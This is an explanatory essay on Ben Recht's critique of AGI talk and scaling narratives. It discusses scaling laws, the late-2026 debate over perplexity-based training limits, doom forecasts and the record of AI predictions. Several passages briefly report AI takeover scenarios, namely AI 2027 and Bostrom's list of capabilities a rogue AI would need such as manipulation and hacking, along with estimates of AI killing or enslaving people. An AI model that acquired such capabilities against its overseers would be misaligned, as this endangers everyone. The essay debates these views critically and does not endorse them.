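# Ben Recht's skepticism of AGI rhetoric and scaling narratives

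## Who Ben Recht is and what the scaling argument claims

Ben Recht is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley. He criticizes how people in and around his field talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Recht doubts that the term refers to anything well defined. He also rejects the scaling narrative, the claim that continued growth in computing power, data and training will bring language models to general intelligence.

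Recht studies machine learning and optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of some quantity. His blog, arg min, is named after the notation for the input at which a function is smallest, and training a language model amounts to a search for such an input. He wrote the textbooks *Optimization for Data Analysis*, with Stephen J. Wright, and *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, with Moritz Hardt, before *The Irrational Decision* (2026), his book for general readers.

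The new book goes back to the 1940s, when mathematicians wanted computers to act as ideal rational agents. Recht argues that they settled on a peculiar definition of rationality that turns any decision into a calculation of statistical risk. He argues that this definition then spread well beyond the problems it suits, and that only people can resolve political questions and questions of value. Kyunghyun Cho's 2026 review, *The Irrational Decision by Recht*, quotes the book's shortest statement of this thesis: "Machines can make decisions. Only people can choose." Cho, a machine learning researcher, recognised his own habits in the book.

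Recht does not doubt that the technology works. In *The World Is Something We Make*, a blog post from October, Recht (2026) calls machine learning "more amazing than I ever imagined it could be" but complains that it is making everyone miserable. In the post, he objects to claims of inevitability. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had just released its S-1, the filing that precedes a public sale of shares, and Recht read it as an invitation to submit to unstoppable momentum. He replied that "no future is inevitable" and proposed that researchers build a fully open language model, in keeping with the habit of sharing data, code and benchmarks that the statistician David Donoho calls frictionless reproducibility.

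The belief in momentum has an argument behind it, though, and a fairly good one. It starts from how developers make language models.

### How a language model learns

A large language model is a neural network, a very long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives the model a passage with the next token hidden. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

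The measure of error in the scaling argument is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it after "I really like". A probability of 20% gives a loss of 1.61, and 50% gives 0.69. The model's loss on a test text is the average over all the tokens in the text. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

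Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. To make it answer questions and complete tasks, developers train it further, usually on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, a program scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. This method also led to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which produce lengthy working before an answer. Using more computation when these models run can improve their answers. In Raschka's summary, pretraining supplies the knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it.

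### The argument in its strongest form

The scaling argument is a chain, and it's strongest when it does not rest everything on pretraining:

1. Loss falls predictably as models, training data and computing power grow.
2. Lower loss brings broader ability.
3. Reinforcement learning and longer computation at the time of use add more ability on top.
4. These gains show no sign of stopping short of most intellectual work, so continued growth leads to general intelligence.

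The scaling argument holds that a model gains broader ability as it gets better at predicting the next token. Past a certain point, it can only improve its predictions by capturing regularities in the things the text is about. Someone who can follow a proof will predict its last line better than someone who only knows how proofs tend to sound. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, makes the boldest current version of this argument in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He holds that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. A compressor and a predictor are the same thing here, because a good code gives short descriptions to probable tokens. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes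 about ten.

The historical record fits the scaling argument. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across many academic subjects, on which random guessing scores 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, which left little room for improvement because errors in the questions limit scores to about 93%.

There is good evidence for the contribution of later training too. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best score to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. The evidence on longer computation is harder to read. Developers tend to plot scores against computing power on a logarithmic axis, where a straight line means that each equal gain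 costs several times as much as the one before. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that brute-force guessing can produce a similar line, so that the published chart for o1 could not establish how much better than brute force it was. (The essay's own guess is that it was better.)

### What the 2022 formula predicts

For the first link in the chain there is an actual equation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this scaling law to their losses:

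L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^a is the penalty for the model's finite size, and B/D^b is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. A and B set the scale of the two penalties, while the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

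Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At that scale, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163. Adding these to 1.69 gives a predicted loss of about 1.94. Making both the model and the data ten times larger lowers the penalties to 0.038 and 0.086, and the loss to about 1.81. Computation grows roughly with N times D, so this improvement requires a hundred times as much computation. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct token rises from about 14% to about 16%.

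The constants were somewhat off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published figure and refitted the equation. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had added to the error. Their refitted equation is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

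| Parameters and tokens | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion, 14 trillion | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion, 140 trillion | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| Perfect predictor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The two versions predict nearly the same loss for the model that existed, but their predictions diverge for larger models. With the original constants, the tenfold model reaches a loss of 1.81, just below the refit's floor for any model. That floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the two versions don't flatly contradict each other, but the gap does show that a good fit at one size is weak evidence of how much further the loss can fall.

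The formula supports the claim that loss falls predictably with scale, but it assumes a supply of fresh text, because Hoffmann and colleagues modelled training that passes over the data about once. Its forecasts are also less reliable far outside the fitted range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the 2022 formula's errors grow as the gap in computing power widens between the models used to fit it and those being forecast. The practical advice has held up better. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended growing model and data in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that guidance robust. Developers often ignore it, though, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Meta's LLaMA-3 8B at about 1,875 tokens per parameter. The survey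 notes that the ratio of 20 is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget.

### From loss to ability

Nothing in the equation refers to a task. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens in most texts are routine. Suppose a worked solution is a thousand tokens long and one of them decides whether the answer is right. Raising the probability of that token from 1% to 99% lowers the average loss by less than 0.005. A large change in ability can therefore produce only a tiny change in loss, and a model can also lower its loss by getting better at things nobody cares about. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows formally that choosing the model with lower perplexity does not always select the more accurate one, since a difference in confidence can outweigh a difference in accuracy.

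A defender of scaling can answer by citing Chinchilla itself. Hoffmann and colleagues gave it the same computing budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The published formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Although that difference is small, Chinchilla did clearly better on a large range of tasks, scoring more than seven points higher on MMLU. This supports the inference from lower loss to greater ability. But researchers observed the correlation after building the model, and they could not have used the formula to predict which scores would rise or by how much.

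Some researchers have tried to predict AGI directly from loss. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, explains one such method, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's "Direct Approach". It uses an ideal judge who must decide whether a person or the model wrote a passage. If a person wrote it, the judge's evidence for that grows by an average of L minus E per token. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, that is about 0.25, so the judge needs roughly 19 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1. For the tenfold model, it takes about 37. Liu estimated that, on this reasoning, a model able to produce human-like science papers would cost some 200 years of the world's economic output. The scaling law, taken alone and literally, therefore made AGI look absurdly expensive. But the standard is very strict, because a paper can be correct and useful long before an ideal judge would mistake it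 for a person's. The calculation also leaves out reinforcement learning.

### The exchange over perplexity

What loss measures became a practical question in late 2026. In an essay of 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's own loss figures and proposed that AI developers adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, records that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea.

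The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase, so they can't be compared with the 1.94 above. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This counts against the view that pretraining had run its course, but it is less clear whether it supports the 2022 law. OpenAI plotted loss against dates, not against computing power as Raschka would have liked, so an outsider can't tell how much of the drop came from scale and how much from better methods or data.

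Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ in loss, though they are almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training and reasoning. He mentions some doubts about the graph, including a change in how the models split text into tokens and the small size of the test set. Still, the models' abilities seem to have improved quickly over a long period while loss, the quantity in the scaling formula, stayed almost flat.

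Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as log-perplexity enters a window of about 0.68 to 0.70. Crossing that 0.02 window would have taken nearly a year at the old pace and would take about seven weeks at the new one. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as writing that he does not know what those capabilities will be. Pachocki thinks loss and ability are strongly connected, but he is unusually candid here about the gap between them.

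Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper whose advice Hoffmann and colleagues revised, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, and he published Anthropic's own curve. He objects to using loss as a limit mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to the model, and that a cap would push companies towards reinforcement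 learning, where he sees a greater risk of AI behaviour departing from what people intend.

These numbers weaken the simple version of the scaling argument, which treats falling loss as a proxy for rising intelligence. They support the broader version, because they show how much ability later training can add to a similar base model. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models with public parameters, capability at a constant base-model loss rose about 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. If it does, the 2022 formula does not describe roughly half of recent progress, and forecasts of general intelligence have to rely on trends in measured ability. The evidence here provides no comparable equation for those trends,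 and there is no agreed level of ability at which general intelligence begins.

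## Why Recht treats AGI talk as belief and salesmanship

Since nobody agrees where general intelligence begins, Recht looks at the people who forecast it. He taught a graduate seminar on forecasting in the autumn of 2026, and when Anthropic went public that November, he ran a "p(doom) week" on his blog. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. He makes most of his case in two essays from that week. A third, from December, adds the theory of forecasting behind it.

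### Doom by computer

Recht opens *The Doom Franchise* (17 November 2026) by describing a "millenarian death cult" in the San Francisco Bay Area that warns of a machine god. He thinks anxious people have long banded together and read their troubles as signs of the end, but now charts and computer simulations lend the prophecy an "illusory objectivity". He cites the population scare of half a century ago as a precedent. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast mass famine in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) supported similar fears with World3, a computer simulation of population, food, industry, resources and pollution.

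World3 came out of the work of Jay Forrester, an electrical engineer who simulated companies, then cities, and finally the world. In *Limits to Simulated Growth* (2026), Recht presents Forrester's argument that policymakers always use models, even if only in their heads, and that a computer model makes its assumptions explicit so people can adjust them. Forrester also argued that a computer model captures feedback effects that intuition misses. Recht finds the same pattern in AI doom arguments, which hold that machine intelligence is growing exponentially and that everyone will die if that growth continues.

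He then adds climate activists, whom he likes better, and two scholars of science and politics. Sheila Jasanoff calls quantified risk assessments and forecasts "technologies of hubris" because they turn value choices into technical questions and so shut out anyone without the approved expertise. Daniel Sarewitz argues that science is badly suited to settling political disputes because scientists who want to disagree can always run another experiment. Each side therefore keeps its forecast until people with power set the science aside and decide.

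The last step is that engineers with enough money and authority can make the world match the drawing. Recht's example is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research and, in one ending, kills nearly everyone. He thinks its makers based it on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives and investors. He concludes that such scenarios are "design documents, not forecasts".

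This step is hard to reconcile with the opening, because nobody was trying to cause the famine Ehrlich predicted. If AI forecasts are plans backed by trillions of dollars, they should come true more often than his did, and his failure is a poor guide to them. Also, only part of *AI 2027* reads like a design document. Companies surely want automated research, but *AI 2027* presents the massacre as a warning. Recht does say that the industry wants its god to rule "either by killing us all or making us pets". He supports this by saying that its members have said so for decades, but he quotes none of them.

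The comparison with population forecasts proves less than it first seems to. Only Ehrlich's forecast has plainly failed. The main World3 run put the collapse in the twenty-first century, and its makers described their curves as tendencies, not dated predictions. World population grew as Ehrlich feared, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to more than 8 billion, but food production grew faster. He was wrong that this growth would lead to catastrophe. Similarly, AI could improve exactly as the charts predict without people losing control of it, so anyone who forecasts doom needs a separate argument for why improvement would lead there. The comparison doesn't rule out such an argument. Climate activists also extrapolate towards disaster with the help of huge simulations, and the planet is warming.

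### Diagnosis and forecast

Recht posted *The Reverent in the Right* (2026) on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He complains that people credit forecasters with "secret sorcery" when their predictions come true, but dismiss critics who saw the same thing coming as haters. He says critics offer a diagnosis of who has power now and what those people want, and that the bad outcome follows if nobody acts on it.

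As evidence, Recht returns to a reading list he made in 2019 for newcomers to AI. The writer Ted Chiang describes the AI god as a way for engineers to avoid their unease about concentrated power and capitalism's pursuit of growth. Maciej Cegłowski, who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, argues against the belief in superintelligence. The historian Stephanie Dick shows how people keep redefining intelligence in relation to technology. The ethicist David Leslie accuses the AI safety movement of presenting fear-mongering as science. Recht says that all four wrote before GPT-2, when there were no large language models, "and yet the stories were the same".

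The dates don't fully support him. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released the full model that November. Cegłowski gave his talk in October 2016 and Chiang published in December 2017, but Dick's essay came out in July 2019 and Leslie's in October. The error barely weakens the argument, since all four were writing years before ChatGPT.

Recht moves from the list to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* named six capabilities that a rogue AI would need: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Recht thinks Anthropic is trying to build a machine with exactly these capabilities, and he calls *AI 2027* "Bostrom fan fiction". He concedes that automated coding has arrived and that Anthropic has largely remade software engineering. He writes that the company has built "Super Stack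 Overflow", after the site where programmers answer each other's questions. He admits that none of his four critics would have expected it to work so well, and adds that OpenAI's own people didn't expect it in 2016 either.

That admission shows the limits of diagnosing motives. An account of what powerful people want is a decent guide to what they will attempt, but not to which attempts will succeed, which is mostly what the dispute over scaling is about.

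### Whether AGI is ill defined

Recht discusses AGI indirectly in the two November essays, drawing on Dick's history and quoting an essay he wrote in 2025. Neither November essay defines AGI or argues that it can't be defined. The 2025 essay describes an "AGI technopoly" whose god reflects Silicon Valley, sharing the values of the people who fund and build it, such as constant optimization and accumulating resources.

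Other critics directly challenge how AGI is defined. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever led chants of "Feel the AGI!" around the office, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used a much more precise test, whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A product that does only a few kinds of work very well could pass the profit test without meeting the charter's definition, and a free model could do most kinds of work without generating any profit.

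A more exact definition of AGI would not settle the matter for Recht, because of what he calls "metrical determinism". In *Beyond the Forecast* (2026), his look back at the seminar on 4 December, he argues that once somebody has turned a question about the world into machine-readable data and a scoring rule, the rest is mechanical and the metric determines the method. Suppose, for example, that it rained on three of the last ten days and a forecaster must pick a single number p as the daily chance of rain. If the penalty is the squared error, the average over those days is 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is smallest at p = 0.3. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the average is 0.3 + 0.4p, which is smallest at p = 0, so the forecaster with the best score never predicts rain. Likewise, the choice of test for AGI goes a long way towards determining when AGI arrives.

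Forecasters can reply by no longer using the word "AGI." Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), insists on asking "time until what?" and borrows two milestones from the AI Futures Project: a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. He also distinguishes when such a system exists from when humans can no longer change course and when everyone is dead.

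This answers much of the charge. Whether AI can take over AI research is an empirical question, whatever we call the result. Someone still has to decide what counts as all white-collar work, but most useful terms have borderline cases. The charge still holds against companies that promise to build AGI without saying how anyone could tell whether they had succeeded.

### Whether the belief resembles a religion

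Recht himself uses religious language. Besides the death cult and the machine god, he writes of "true believers" and of AI builders' "mythologies". *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an essay in The MIT Press Reader, also describes influential people who discuss, and seem to believe in, vengeful future gods. AGI talk resembles religion in that it has an end time, a possible salvation and a close community that keeps revising its prediction of when the end will come.

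But why people hold a belief is a separate question from whether it is true. A talk that Recht recommends, Cegłowski's *Superintelligence* (2016), published on his site Idle Words, illustrates this well. It opens with the physicists preparing to test the atomic bomb in 1945, who worried that the blast could set the atmosphere on fire. Nitrogen nuclei release energy if they are forced together hard enough to fuse, and nobody yet knew whether the reaction would sustain itself. The physicists were a small, secluded group of clever people worrying about the end of the world, but their psychology had no bearing on the answer. They did the calculation and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski therefore goes on to set out the premises of Bostrom's argument one at a time, which Recht's November essays don't do.

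The comparison with religion weakens the evidence from agreement among researchers. If a hundred researchers in the same social circle formed their fears from the same book, their agreement is much weaker evidence than a hundred separate judgments. Recht also says that believers dismiss their failed predictions on the grounds that the exponential is still rising. How forecasters treat their misses is a fair test, and many of them publish dated numerical forecasts that anyone can check.

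### Whether the talk raises money

The timing of AGI talk looks bad because it coincides with Anthropic's public offering, which *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026) calls the largest in history. The company priced its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had set. Investors would value a company on the verge of superintelligence more highly than one with a good coding tool. Governments are also an audience for AGI talk. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the United States under both Biden and Trump as "chief enabler" of American firms in the race to AGI, through investment, executive power and a reluctance to regulate.

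Talk of doom is a stranger kind of advertisement. Reece (2026) quotes a Reuters report that Anthropic planned to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of either salesmanship or sincerity. Recht himself thinks such talk helps turn the public against AI. In *Less Popular Than Coal* (2026), written the day after the November elections, he reports that nearly fifty measures on data centres were on American ballots and that all of them looked likely to limit construction. One reason he gives for the public's dislike of AI is that prominent employees "gleefully" put the chance of their company killing everyone above 10%. The same talk could attract investors while repelling voters, but a benefit to the company doesn't show that people talk this way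 to get it.

Suppose, though, that a company would announce that AGI was approaching whether or not it was. The announcement is then equally probable in both cases, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and hearing it shouldn't change a listener's odds. A seller's interest can make a claim worthless as evidence without making it evidence for the opposite, so the listener has to look for other evidence.

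Recht's reading list also weakens the charge of salesmanship. If the stories were the same in 2016, people were telling them before anyone had a chatbot to sell. The stories therefore seem more likely to have started as a belief that companies later found useful than as a sales pitch.

### The reply that they mean it

Safety researchers say they do believe it. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" wrote Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, who put the probability above 10% within the next decade. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of misalignment disrupting normal life within a single year at perhaps 20%, possibly through death or enslavement. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes both and accepts that they are sincere, but is puzzled by their calm. He thinks someone who believed this ought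 to be out of his mind with fear, yet Hubinger had taken a job at a leading AI company. Wennerberg's charitable explanation is that these researchers have trained themselves to stay calm because they take the danger seriously.

Some people's conduct supports the reply. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, predicts a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and, as Mowshowitz reports, wants development to pause, which does little to sell a product. The reply also applies to executives. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within six months, Mowshowitz bet against him. But in remarks quoted in *Yes AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, Mowshowitz saw no benefit to Anthropic in making such a claim unless Amodei believed it.

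Recht doesn't answer Hubinger by name. He comes closest in *The Doom Franchise*, where he concedes that AI doomsayers, like climate activists, are "sincerely convinced they are right". So his argument doesn't depend on anyone lying. Sincere people can still build what they think is inevitable, and their belief may make them better at raising money. This is a stronger position than an accusation of fraud, but it doesn't refute Hubinger's 10% figure. Sincerity doesn't support the figure either, which has to be judged by the reasons given for it.

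### Todd's scores

If AGI talk were mainly hype, forecasts should have predicted more progress than occurred. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, checked this in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by comparing 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He used the trend projections in his own article, the formal forecasts that he and others made for a panel called LEAP from August 2025, and some published surveys and scenarios. The panel let him compare forecasts from AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events).

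| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working hours | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
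| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were more bullish than most. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, but only slightly. What they expected in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. The worst forecast was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026.

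His own errors had two sources. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that future progress would fall halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misread the early scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

The method is informal. Todd chose the comparisons himself, and only five of his own panel forecasts could be scored. Three results fell inside his stated ranges, and the other two forecasts were far too slow. The questions aren't independent, because one burst of progress would raise several results at once. He also reports progress at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure from the scenario's own makers. His median forecast for the revenue of all the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high. Still, the misses across the table are large and nearly all in one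 direction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that talk of rapid progress was mostly salesmanship. They don't show that AGI is near, since no row of the table measures AGI, and Todd notes that, as he and most forecasters expected, large effects on economic output and employment have not appeared.

### What Recht can say to the record

Recht doesn't reply to Todd by name, but he has several possible answers. The most direct is that the record is worse than its admirers think. He calls the concrete predictions in *AI 2027* a "decidedly mixed bag", and says that many had already happened when it was written and many others never did. The only failed prediction he names is that the stock market would rise 30% this year, led by the chipmaker Nvidia. One example is weak support for "many", and Todd's figures are stronger evidence.

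Good prediction doesn't prove understanding. In *The Unholy Methods of Soothsayers* (2026), Recht says that this can be proved mathematically, and he teaches a technique called defensive forecasting to show it. In a toy version, a forecaster counts a rainy day as 1 and a dry day as 0, and keeps a running total of outcome minus forecast. The forecast is one half on the first day. After that, it is 1 whenever the total is above zero and 0 whenever it is below. The total always stays between minus one half and one half, whatever the weather. After 100 days, even a forecaster who knows no meteorology will have an average forecast within half a percentage point of the actual frequency of rain.

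The proof is sound, but it doesn't explain the forecasts that Todd scored. The trick needs many similar questions, quick feedback and a score that averages over all of them, and a panellist who predicts a benchmark result 16 months ahead has none of these.

Recht's remaining argument is that the forecasts were design documents. If they came true because companies spent trillions to make that happen, then nobody needed special insight to make them. This is partly right, particularly for revenue and for coding, which Recht says was in Anthropic's pitch in 2021. It is a good argument against inevitability, because people can change or refuse a plan, but it weakens the case for doubting what the technology can do. Money doesn't guarantee results, as Recht knows, since he calls macroeconomic forecasting a "failed post-war project". A plan that succeeds must at least have been feasible, which many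 sceptics denied.

Recht advises people to predict less and prepare more, by imagining what might happen and deciding how they would respond. Nobody can predict the day of an earthquake, he points out in the same essay, but a rough sense of frequency and risk is enough to inform building rules and emergency plans. In *Qualitative Forecasts* (2026), he draws on the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that firefighters and doctors work from plausible stories based on long experience, without numerical odds.

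This brings Recht close to some of the people he mocks. *AI 2027* is a story about what might happen. Mowshowitz thinks AI able to take over AI research has a little under an even chance of arriving in 2027. He says a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, and also bad if it fails when such AI arrives later. Recht and Mowshowitz could probably agree on that rule. They would still disagree about how much to spend on preparing for 2027, which depends on how probable the danger is.

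## What Recht thinks language models are and why they improved

How likely that danger is depends partly on what a language model is. Recht takes most of his answer from Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University who spoke at a New York University workshop on AI and culture in March 2026. In *Cosma Shalizi Is Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), his account of the talk, Recht writes that Claude isn't a person and calls it a "mechanized intellect" and a "Lore Laundering Machine". Shalizi was happy with the summary. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026), on his blog Three-Toed Sloth, he said that Recht had "scooped" him "in the most generous way possible".

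### Mechanised tradition

In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) starts with retrieval. A model's output depends on particular training documents, and someone with the right tools and access can estimate how much each one influenced an answer. But the model can't memorise everything, and it produces text it could never have memorised, so it must also synthesise.

It can do this because it has learned formulas, by which Shalizi means templates, tropes, genres and any other pattern that recurs in text. People use formulas too. Singers of oral epics relied on stock phrases, and scientific papers follow a standard layout so readers can find the reagents quickly. Formulas pass from person to person as traditions, and "Following a tradition means not having to think for oneself."

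Shalizi means that partly as praise. He borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to one person and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence that a society has stored and shares. It took intelligence to invent the alphabet, but millions of people who could never have invented it learn to use it. Shalizi concludes that generative AI mechanises tradition, because it gives its users the outward forms of a great many traditions at once.

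The idea has a longer history. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), Shalizi credits the psychologist Alison Gopnik with the view that language models are cultural technologies, like writing and printing, which change how people pass on what they know. He says that a model used to write a job application connects the applicant to the people who wrote hundreds or thousands of earlier letters.

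Recht accepts nearly all of this and says that retrieval, synthesis and formula aren't even controversial. He adds that training after pretraining warps the output. He and Shalizi seem to disagree about one piece of evidence. Shalizi suspects that a model may learn the forms of a tradition without its inner structure, and he cites a 2025 study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues for the possibility that the result is "a shambles". They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the orbits of planets. Recht (2025), in *Metascience of pull requests*, had already dismissed experiments of this kind. He wrote that a transformer trained only on orbits "says nothing about LLMs", because it has not trained on the language of the internet.

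### One prompt

Recht's example comes from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one short story in 99 ways. On a crowded bus, a man with a long neck and an odd hat accuses his neighbour of jostling him, then throws himself onto an empty seat. Two hours later a friend tells him his overcoat needs another button.

Suppose a user pastes in the story and asks a model to retell it as a one-star online review of the bus company. Queneau published his book in 1947, so it contains no such version. A search engine could find the story and some real reviews of buses, but the user would have to combine them. The model takes the neck, the hat and the jostling from the prompt. It has learned from the many reviews in its training data how angry customers open, what they complain about and how they sign off. At each step it favours tokens that suit both the story and the genre.

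Shalizi describes the prompt as a condition. The model estimates which texts are likely to follow it and samples an answer from that estimate. A table of exact matches would return nothing for a prompt it did not contain, so the model relies on smoothing, which means treating contexts that look different as similar. In a toy version, a program compares the new passage with three old ones and weights them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 by similarity. If "stars" came next in the passages weighted 0.7 and 0.1, and "refund" in the other, the program gives "stars" a probability of 0.8. A real model makes these comparisons using parameters learned in training, without keeping a list of old passages.

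Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin, whose work Recht describes in the same essay, tested how well models imitate Queneau. They showed 186 people pairs of texts, one from the English translation of the book and one from a model, and asked which better captured a given style. They collected 930 judgments.

| Share choosing the AI text | People | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No labels | 55% | 50% |
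| Correct labels | 48% | 30% |
| Swapped labels | 62% | 64% |

The label shifted people's choices by 14 points and the models' choices by 34. Recht finds this predictable and thinks little of survey experiments in general. Still, the result fits his view well, because preferring a human author is a convention and the models reproduced it in exaggerated form.

### Prediction without a theory of the data

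Recht is comfortable with machines that predict well even if nobody can explain why. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman divided statisticians into two cultures, one that models how the data arose and one that treats the process as unknown and looks for whatever algorithm predicts best. Breiman had worked on forecasting the next day's ozone level, for example. A statistician could write equations for how sunlight and exhaust gases produce ozone, or fit a neural network to records of past days.

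Recht (2026), in *Predictive Models Are Never Clean*, sides with Breiman and his neural networks. He writes that autoregression, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the ones before it, "has won out by brute force." But he thinks it has won only at prediction, which he doesn't count as understanding. In his view, almost everything worth interpreting lies in the data and the training objective, and reading a network's parameters is like studying a book through the bits of its zip file. He thinks understanding more requires experiments that rule out explanations.

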